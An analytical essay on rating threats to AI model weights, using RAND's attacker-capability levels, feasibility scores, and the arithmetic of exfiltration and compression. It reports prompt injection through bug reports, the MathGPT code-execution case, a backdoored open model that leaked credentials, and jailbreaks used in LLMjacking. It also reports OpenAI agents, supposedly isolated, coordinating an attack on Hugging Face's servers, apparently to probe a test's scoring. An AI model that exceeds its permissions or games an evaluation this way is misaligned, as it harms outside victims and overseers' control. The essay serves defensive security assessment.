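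Once the developer starts using the model for its own work, many more employees can send it requests, but few of them need access to the weights. The risk shifts from copying the weights towards misusing the model and its connected systems. Internal use may also begin before the public release, when a theft would add the most harm.

A public endpoint gives query access to anyone who signs up, but the number of people who can read the weights can stay almost the same. RAND includes token probabilities and customer fine-tuning in this environment, so it covers the first two rungs of the ladder. Customers expect the service to always be available, which limits how far the developer can isolate the servers that hold the weights.

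When a customer runs the model on its own premises, fewer strangers can send it requests, but the developer no longer chooses the administrators or guards the building. If the invented developer licensed its model to five such customers, its threat model would have to include five more sets of administrators, cloud hosts and vendors, and a thief could pick the weakest. On-premises deployment is probably the worst of the five environments for keeping weights confidential, unless the weights sit inside hardware that resists copying.

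### How access substitutes for skill

Access spares an attacker work. To steal the invented developer's weights, an outsider has to get into the company's network, obtain the rights of someone who can read the file, and move a terabyte out without being stopped. An ordinary employee starts inside the network, and a reader only has to get the file out. If an attacker of ordinary skill succeeds at these steps 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, given success at the steps before, the chances are:

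outsider = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%

employee who cannot read the weights = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

reader = 50%

A much more capable outsider might succeed at the same steps 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, which also gives about a 50% chance of completing all three. In this invented example, a highly skilled attacker with no access is about as likely to succeed as a low-skilled attacker with read access.

These chances are per attempt, so the assessor also has to consider how many attempts to expect. If each of the 50 readers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.5%. With twenty independent attempts by ordinary outsiders, the chance of at least one success is about 18%, even though each attempt is far less likely to work. RAND gives the same caution about its feasibility scores, which describe a single operation.

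Attackers often gain further access by stealing credentials. Those who breached the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. The attackers used it to record the employee's keystrokes and captured a password that opened sensitive company material. Attackers can also start with a supplier. Those who stole customer data from the retailer Target first got into its heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to Target's network. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, entered the login company Okta through one of its vendors and gained access to 366 other companies.

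Attackers can sometimes gain higher levels of access cheaply. RAND cites a phishing service that costs $400 a month and can get past multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people bypass normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Someone in the legal department might have all the relevant encryption keys, and so have as much access as an administrator while being easier to fool.

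An attacker who can query the endpoint can learn about the model without breaking into anything. Model extraction uses a model's answers to work out its architecture or parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues say it is often a step towards stronger attacks that require this knowledge. An attacker with an employee's stolen credentials might also reset the counters that limit a customer's requests, which would make distillation easier.

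The rating should still use the rung where the attacker started. If a criminal group steals a reader's password, it started as an outsider and needed the capability to steal that password. Rating the group as a reader would leave out the hardest part of the attack. Recording the easiest known way to reach each rung from the one below is also useful, because a short list of readers gives little protection if their passwords are easy to steal.

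### AI agents that hold credentials

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands or editing files. It often needs an account or a digital key to do this, which gives it the same access an employee would have with that account or key. An agent that can start training jobs belongs in the same category as the engineers who can start them, even if the company thinks of it as a tool.

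An agent is different because outsiders may be able to direct it through the text it reads. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page and hijack the agent that reads it. The attacker needs only resource control, but the agent acts with its own permissions. For example, the invented developer might let an agent read public bug reports and edit the training code. Anyone who can file a bug report would then have a possible route to the training pipeline. The assessor should list the agent at the rung its credentials reach, and list everyone who can supply text to it as a possible user of those credentials.

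RAND describes an early case of an outsider gaining use of a model's permissions. The application MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into program code, which it then ran. An attacker who started with only the ability to ask questions wrote one that made the model produce code to access the application's environment variables, the settings in which programs often store passwords and keys.

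An agent may also misuse access without any outsider directing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Threat models usually include only attackers with a reason to act, which works poorly for agents because their behaviour is hard to predict from the purpose their owner gave them. It is safer to assess what damage an agent could do with its permissions.

Those permissions matter whichever model the agent runs on. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that security depends on the agent's identity, permissions, guardrails and logs as well as on whether the model's weights are open. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes open models. The point still holds for credentials, since an agent with an administrator's key and a closed model can do more damage inside a company than one with an open model and no key.

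### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has the same access to them, and the developer can't undo this. Tse and colleagues note that many safety procedures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. With open weights, the developer can't see who is running the model or trace a case of misuse back to its source.

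In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies warn that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights. Closed models often come with guardrails and security monitoring, but open ones often arrive as bare files, so the organisation running one may have to supply the missing protections. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that the organisation can update quickly, including input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. Retraining a model and redistributing its weights may be too slow to keep up with new threats.

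The operator therefore needs an access ladder of its own. A hospital that downloads an open model has no reason to keep the original weights secret, but it still has to protect patients' requests and stop anyone from altering its copy. It has its own users, administrators and cloud host, and perhaps agents with credentials. If it fine-tunes the model on patient records, the new weights may reveal private information, so it again matters who can read them.

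The operator also has to check any model it downloads, since someone may have tampered with it on the way. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, and that the altered model leaked a project's credentials when triggered. The guidance recommends cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file matches the one its developer published.

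Microsoft and NVIDIA think the risk of open weights depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Some operators, such as Hugging Face after the attack on its servers, have good reason to want control over those safeguards. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model running on its own machines, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*.

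Not everyone who is allowed to download a model can run it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Since everyone has full access to these models, differences in how likely actors are to misuse them come mostly from differences in capability.

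Publishing a model's weights can affect closed models too. Vassilev and colleagues report that some text strings that researchers devise using an open model's weights also get past the safeguards of closed models. An anonymous user of the invented developer's endpoint could therefore prepare an attack using someone else's open model, even though the developer has never published anything.

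## Rating the capability of attackers

Two people with free accounts on the invented developer's endpoint have the same access, but one may be a hobbyist with a spare weekend and the other may work for a foreign intelligence service. The capability factor in the risk rating accounts for this difference.

### Five levels of operational capacity

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined RAND's scale by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation.

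| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hacking |
| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
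| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

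The maximum budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. An assessor who is wrong by one level may therefore misjudge the attacker's budget by a factor of 100.

The levels apply to operations, and one organisation can run operations at several levels. A capable hacker group that attacks whichever companies happen to be vulnerable is running an OC2 operation, even if it could do much more. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The assessor should therefore ask how much an attacker would spend on this target. A billion dollars is a lot even for a state; according to RAND, North Korea's total investment in cyber operations is allegedly around $400 million to $800 million.

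OC3 covers both cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Insiders have much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but significant access. RAND grouped the two because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

### How RAND scored 38 attack vectors

RAND's researchers collected possible attack vectors from published work and from experts. They kept a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They kept a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely, or because several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories, which range from running unauthorised code to armed break-ins and bribery.

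RAND interviewed 32 people: six government national security staff, six prominent figures from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. These experts gave initial estimates of feasibility, commented on RAND's tentative scores over several rounds, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rough summaries of opinion, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass", and a score may reflect only a few people's views. The researchers set aside opinions that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

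A feasibility score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives eight of the 38 rows. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the security community have not yet found or fixed.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
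| Exploiting flaws that the target has not patched, though a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising outside code that the target builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or persuading them to cooperate | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate inside the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distilling the model through its outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
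| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the 38 vectors scores 4 or 5 for OC1, but two do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The number rises most, by 11 each time, from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, which are also the steps where the budget increases a hundredfold. Nine vectors, including placing a job candidate, score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. A developer mainly has to worry about these attacks if it expects a state to target it.

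For these scores, RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only widely available defences, equivalent to the lowest of its five security levels. For many vectors, attackers should have a lower chance of success against a well-defended developer. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the target has that defence, so the assumed company differs slightly between rows.

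Each score also describes the actor in the category who is best at that attack, which matters most for OC3. The OC3 score of 4 for finding zero-days presumably describes a hacking syndicate, and a disgruntled researcher may have no chance of finding one. An assessor who copies the whole OC3 column for an employee at the invented developer would be rating an attacker with a syndicate's skills and an insider's access, who may not exist.

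Success means completing one step that directly helps the attacker steal the weights. A 5 for social engineering means that a syndicate has more than an 80% chance of completing that step, but its chance of stealing the model may be lower because it may still have to find the file and copy it out.

Finally, the scores include willingness. An attack counts as likely only if the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and danger. A low score can therefore have different causes. For example, OC4 scores 2 for an armed break-in, which a foreign intelligence service might be able to organise but rarely think worthwhile. The three-factor rating leaves intent to the threat model, so an assessor who lowers the likelihood again because an attacker would fear getting caught is counting the same thing twice.

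### Repeated attempts and chains of steps

If an operation succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A 10% chance of success scores 1, which RAND describes as likely infeasible. This lowest band is too wide for that description when attacks are frequent. Twenty attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, compared with 18% for the earlier outsiders with a 1% chance each. Every attempt in both groups would still score 1. An assessor who expects many attempts should estimate a probability within the band before dismissing the vector.

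The number of attempts should include only those against the target being assessed. A state that runs 100 OC4 operations a year spreads them over many targets. If five were aimed at the invented developer and each had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 41%.

Chains of steps lower the attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker compromises one of the open-source packages in the invented developer's training code and then has to gain the rights of someone who can read the weights. The first step scores 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. The second, which RAND calls expanding illegitimate access, scores 3 for OC2 and 5 for OC3. Using the midpoint of each band gives:

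OC2: 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

OC3: 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

The OC3 attacker is 2.3 times as likely as the OC2 attacker to complete the first step and 1.8 times as likely to complete the second, but 4.2 times as likely to complete both. Small differences in capability compound over a long attack. The ends of the bands give wide ranges for the chance of completing both steps, 8% to 24% for OC2 and 48% to 80% for OC3, and neither range accounts for getting the file out of the building.

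Attackers can often choose between several routes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks using RAND's levels and distinguished three ways in which techniques combine. If two independent techniques each have a 30% chance of working, an attacker who needs both succeeds 9% of the time. An attacker who needs only one succeeds 51% of the time if they can try both, but 30% of the time if they must commit to one. Developers should worry most about attackers who can try several routes, since RAND thinks a single vulnerable vector is enough in most cases to compromise an organisation's security.

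Most of these calculations assume that the outcome of one attempt or step has no bearing on the next. Shared defences and shared tools break that assumption. Suppose all 20 operations against the invented developer depend on the same flaw. There is a 50% chance that the developer has the flaw, and if it does, each operation succeeds 20% of the time. Each operation still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 88% to:

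0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20) ≈ 49%

If there were a 10% chance that the flaw existed and every attack on it worked, 20 attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. The same is true of criminals who rent the same phishing kit, since a defence that stops one will probably stop the others.

When an attack requires a chain of steps, dependence between the steps tends to help the attacker. If the password that lets the OC2 attacker into the build system also opens the store of weights, the chance of completing both steps could be as high as 30%, the chance of completing the harder step alone. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with moving between machines inside a network, where an attacker who finds a working method once can use it again. They therefore ask experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic during an attack.

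RAND's scores already reflect whether the attacker can carry out any attacks that must come first, so multiplying two scores may count the first step twice and make the theft look too unlikely. The product is useful for comparing attackers, but I would not treat 15% as an estimate of how often an OC2 group would succeed.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords and exploiting software flaws. Their views varied much more on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. Answers varied especially on direct access to zero-days at scale and on side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed that nobody could be confident about the scores.

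They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attackers with the best chance of stealing a well-guarded model. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Cost estimates can also mislead. An analyst might price a working attack on the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. RAND concludes that its assessments may well underestimate the threat.

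A later RAND study shows how much the results depend on the asset and the rating method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five levels to the theft of research know-how, such as a better way to train models. The study identified 44 vectors and consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in May 2025. The experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and compromised software packages. In 2024, compromised packages had scored only 1 for OC1.

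This isn't good evidence that amateurs became more capable between the two studies. An idea can leak in a conversation, but stealing the weights requires moving terabytes of data. The experts in the later study also rated each attack vector as either feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to scores from 1 to 5. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed. Assessors shouldn't read the newer scores as probabilities or use them to update the 2024 table.

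The 2026 study also suggests that experts' backgrounds affect their ratings. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical defences, such as soundproofing and shielding against side-channel attacks, were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. An assessor's threat model could therefore depend heavily on which group they consult.

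### One scale or six attributes

A single scale simplifies, because an attacker's skill, money, time, infrastructure and access often don't rise together. A wealthy company may have no hackers, and an employee with a modest salary may be able to copy the weights. RAND acknowledges this limitation of its scale, but argues that companies and policymakers need some ranking of attackers to match stronger models with stronger security. Because the definitions are explicit, an assessor can pick the level that best fits an attacker and adjust the defences where the attacker differs from it.

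Zhang's thesis instead rates six attributes separately. It concerns people who misuse open-weight models, but most of the attributes also apply to thieves. One worked example is a five-person criminal group that wants quick profits.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing tools | Redefines what the field thinks possible | Builds workflows around models |
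| Prior knowledge of the field of attack | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more people | A few people under informal leadership |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Controls its own purpose-built infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
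| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | One day to one week |

This group is hard to place on RAND's scale because its budget suggests OC3, its size falls between OC2 and OC3, and its time horizon is closer to OC1. Zhang contrasts it with a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for several months, with expert training but less than $1,000. The researcher needs help with planning and the criminals need help with technical knowledge, even though someone might describe both as moderately capable.

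The six attributes describe such attackers better, but they are less useful for rating a theft. Access is not a separate attribute, so an insider's privileges count as infrastructure, in the same tier as a university laboratory. States are also hard to tell apart in the matrix, because its top tiers begin at $10 million, 100 people and six months. RAND's OC4 and OC5 differ a hundredfold in budget but would look nearly the same in most rows.

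The larger problem is that the matrix has no feasibility scores. Five attributes have five tiers each and one has four, which makes 12,500 possible attackers. Rating all of them on 38 vectors would take 475,000 scores, compared with RAND's 190. It makes more sense for the assessor to start with the RAND level that fits best, note the attributes on which the attacker differs, and change only the scores those attributes affect. For an employee who can read the weights, the assessor would lower the OC3 score for zero-days and rate the copying of the file separately.

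### How AI assistance changes the scores

RAND's scores date from 2024, when AI was much less useful to attackers. Murray and colleagues report that in May of that year OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 later solved about 60%.

AISI's 2026 measurements suggest that OC1 is among the most out-of-date parts of the scale. In July, the two best US models more often than not finished a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An OC1 attacker has several days but lacks the expertise, and a model might now supply much of it, at least once the attacker is inside a poorly defended network.

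AI also lets attackers buy skill. Zhang's thesis cites 2026 AISI research in which models had higher success rates on cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets, which let them do more work on a problem. Earlier tests with small budgets therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could do. In April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cost $3 per million output tokens, so an OC1 budget of $1,000 would have bought about 330 million output tokens, ignoring the cost of input. Whether that is enough depends on the attack, but an attacker with a small budget is no longer limited to the work one person can do.

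If an attacker has a good AI model, the assessor should raise the scores for the individual vectors it helps with, not the attacker's level. AI can help someone find software flaws or write convincing messages, but it doesn't give them legal cover, a spy inside the company or the ability to intercept communications. If a model made a lone amateur as good as a syndicate at finding zero-days, the amateur's score for that vector would rise from 1 to 4, but their score for placing a job candidate would stay at 1.

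Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased risk in seven of their nine scenarios, with no consistent advantage for attackers at the lower or higher levels. The available estimates therefore don't show that AI mainly helps weak attackers. These figures come from expert judgement and from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their results suggest that AI can increase both the number and quality of attacks. If AI let a group run 20 operations instead of five, each with a 10% chance of success, its chance of at least one success would rise from 41% to 88%. Doubling the success rate of the original five to 20% would raise it only to 67%.

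According to Zhang's thesis, Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework makes the common argument that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the OC3 level. The argument is plausible as long as stealing weights takes skills those people can't buy. It becomes weaker as models provide more of those skills, so a developer that relies on it should keep checking whether it holds when attackers use the best models available to them.

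### Attackers that are not people

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably been responsible.

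The attack doesn't fit any of RAND's levels. If each agent counts as a person, the number of attackers falls between OC4 and OC5, but the attack's three-day duration is closer to OC1. Its budget is hard to rate because nobody had set aside money for attacking Hugging Face, and the agents ran on a leading AI company's computing resources. Counting agents as people is also questionable, since hundreds of copies of similar models may share the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, which would make their attempts far from independent.

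The agents' motive is even harder to fit into a conventional threat model. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, which an assessor at Hugging Face is unlikely to have listed as a reason to attack the company. RAND also assumes in its scores that an attacker weighs the costs and risks before going ahead, but an assessor can't count on the threat of prison to deter an agent.

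Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss AI systems as a source of leaks, for example when a coding assistant reveals restricted research to an employee who shouldn't see it. But they keep the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5, which describe groups of people. For AI agents, an assessor also needs to record things like how many copies run at once, which outside systems they can reach, and how long they could operate before someone noticed and stopped them.

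## Copying model weights compared with stealing a physical product

Theft of model weights is unusually hard to notice because the original stays where it was, and an attack does more damage if nobody notices it in time. Conventional risk assessment developed largely around goods that are missing once stolen. Nuclear material is a useful comparison because governments guard it against well-resourced attackers and a single theft could contribute to very high harm, but several assumptions that hold for plutonium don't hold for a file. A thief still has to deal with file size, network capacity and the need for hardware, and a developer can use all three to its advantage.

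### Detecting a theft that leaves nothing missing

The operator of a nuclear plant takes stock much as a shop does. It measures its plutonium at the start of a period, records everything that arrives and leaves, and measures again at the end:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and finds 512 kg at the end. It should have 520 kg, so 8 kg are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kg as roughly the amount someone would need for a bomb. Investigators would therefore look for a theft even if no alarm had gone off.

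Stocktaking can miss a theft. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of nuclear material a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the 10 kg error could hide the loss of enough material for a bomb. Plants therefore also rely on guards, cameras and seals, but stocktaking gives them another chance to discover a theft that got past those defences.

Stocktaking can't reveal the theft of model weights, because if someone copies a developer's 1-terabyte file, the developer still has the original. A checksum, which is a short code computed from the file, changes if anyone alters the file but not if someone copies it. The evidence of copying is in records such as logs of who read the file and how much data left the network, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete those records.

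A conventional assessment can assume that the owner will eventually discover a loss. An assessor of model weights can't assume this, and has to ask which records would show someone making a copy, who reviews them and how soon. If those records are poor, a year without a known theft is weak evidence that nobody has copied the weights.

### Recall and the time available to respond

When police recover stolen plutonium, the thief no longer has it, but if they seize a computer that holds stolen weights, the thief may still have another copy, and nobody can prove otherwise. An assessor used to physical goods may lower the harm rating when the owner is likely to recover what was stolen, but should not do so for weights.

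Developers can withdraw access to a model that runs on their own servers, but not to a stolen copy that someone else is running. CBS News reports that after Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

A developer permanently loses control of stolen weights, but the added harm from the theft may be temporary. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so stolen material remains usable in a weapon for longer than any security plan lasts. In contrast, the advantage a thief gains from a stolen model shrinks as open models catch up. A developer that discovers the theft quickly can also limit the harm by warning others and helping them fix the software flaws that its model is good at finding.

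Since nobody can take the copy back, the response has to come before the copy is complete. People who plan physical protection compare the same times when they decide how strong to make a vault. The defender stops the theft if:

time to notice + time to respond < time the thief needs

Walls and locks increase the time a thief needs to steal a physical product. A thief who has already reached model weights spends most of the time transferring the file. If staff notice the transfer immediately but take an hour to cut the connection, they will be too late to stop a copy that takes 13 minutes but can easily stop one that takes nine days. Guards who reach a vault too late can still chase the truck, but staff have no equivalent way to recover copied weights.

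### What one breach yields

A thief who wants plutonium for two bombs must steal about 16 kg, either by taking more at once or by getting past the guards again. A thief who has stolen 1 terabyte of weights can make a second copy for the price of a disk. Unlike with most goods, the harm therefore doesn't grow with the quantity stolen. Part of a model is also less useful than part of a bomb's plutonium, because a tenth of the weights won't run as a model with a tenth of the ability. The assessor should usually rate the theft of a complete copy and separately estimate how close an attacker could get to obtaining one.

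One breach can also supply copies of the weights to any number of people. A threat model for weights therefore has to list people who might receive a copy, including novices who could never have broken in, as well as attackers who could carry out the theft. A conventional threat model lists only the attackers, because they are the ones who will have the goods. The harm rating for stolen weights depends on whether the thief is likely to keep them, sell them or post them online. An assessor might reasonably expect a foreign intelligence service to keep them and an activist to publish them.

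Operators are commonly advised to spread physical stock across several sites because this limits the loss from any one theft, but each extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to take the whole model. Suppose an operator divides its plutonium equally among ten vaults, and each has an independent 1% chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 9.6%, but each theft takes only a tenth of the stock, so the expected loss is 1% of the stock. If the hypothetical developer keeps a full copy of its weights in each of ten places with the same chance of theft, there is a 9.6% chance that somebody obtains the entire model.

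### Use without possession

An outsider can use a model that never leaves the developer's servers, whereas plutonium must leave its vault before anyone can make a bomb from it. An assessor therefore can't assume that whoever guards a model also controls its use.

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had limited the model to about 40 organisations, said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people in those organisations probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If the report is right, the group gained use of a restricted model's capabilities without copying its weights.

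Criminals also steal access to models to make money, a practice that security researchers call LLMjacking. According to Google and its security company Mandiant, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for unprotected models and uses them to plan break-ins. The security company Symantec discovered the tool using a decoy server, which received more than 127,000 outside requests while Symantec was monitoring it.

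Unauthorised use needs its own rating because it is easier to end than a theft of weights. The owner can revoke a stolen key, and a commercial model's safeguards remain in place. The operators of the tool that Symantec found had to include a jailbreak (text meant to get a model past its refusals) in their requests, which a thief with the weights would not need to do. An assessor should therefore rate unauthorised use as less harmful than theft in most cases, but more likely, since the attacker may need only one password or key.

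### How long copying takes

A thief who has reached the weights still has to move them:

copying time = size ÷ (compression factor × transfer rate)

Storage is usually measured in bytes and network speed in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so 1 terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The compression factor is the original size divided by the compressed size. The table gives times for the invented developer's file.

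| Transfer rate | No compression | 4-fold compression | 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 5.8 days |

Data centres normally have fast connections, so the developer can't rely on file size alone to protect the weights. It has to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. The limit should be close to what customers need, which is very little for text. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes.

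If the invented developer has a million such users, their answers total 30 gigabytes a day. With outgoing data capped at that amount, a thief would need at least 33 days to move 1 terabyte, even using the entire allowance and leaving none for customers. If each user also receives one 1.5-megabyte image a day, legitimate traffic rises to about 1.5 terabytes a day, and a cap set at that level would cut the minimum to 16 hours. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images or voice, and limiting the data that passes between them.

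These limits work only if they cover every network connection out of the protected servers, including those for maintenance and backups. They also don't stop an employee who can plug in a disk from carrying the weights out, since 1 terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. In the earlier example, the reader had a 50% chance of getting the file out. Network limits reduce that chance only if the developer also prevents people from copying the weights to portable storage.

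Slower copying also gives the defender more time to notice. If the chance of detection is p each day and the copy takes T days, the thief's chance of finishing first is:

(1 − p)^T

If p is 5%, a thief copying at 1 megabit a second has less than a 1% chance of finishing an uncompressed copy undetected, but a 74% chance after 16-fold compression. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief will almost certainly finish undetected with or without compression. Compression matters most to developers that already limit outgoing data, because it can undo much of the benefit of those limits.

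### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues note that two-fold or even four-fold compression is common, and that research on efficient models has achieved high fidelity at up to about four-fold. Those methods must produce a model that runs well while compressed, but a thief can accept a damaged model, decompress it later and repair it with further training. The researchers tested how much smaller the file could be under this looser requirement.

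Two small open-weight models were compressed, then trained again to recover the lost ability. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The original models use 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
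| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The smaller model lost little at that level, and repairing it took only 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the original amount. The larger model lost 22 points at a milder level of compression. Its repair used only 50 million tokens, which may explain some of the difference, but the result poorly supports the paper's claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs".

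The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model ten times the size of the larger one in the table. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of what the restored model could do. Larger models had smaller errors by this measure, so a leading model may well compress better than the two in the table, but the 160-fold figure is not established.

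For the invented developer, 16-fold compression is a sensible cautious assumption when estimating copying time, though it may leave the thief with a worse model. If the harm rating depends on an advanced skill such as finding zero-days, a general-knowledge test can't show whether that skill would survive compression. The best way to find out would be to compress and repair the developer's own model, then repeat the dangerous-capability tests.

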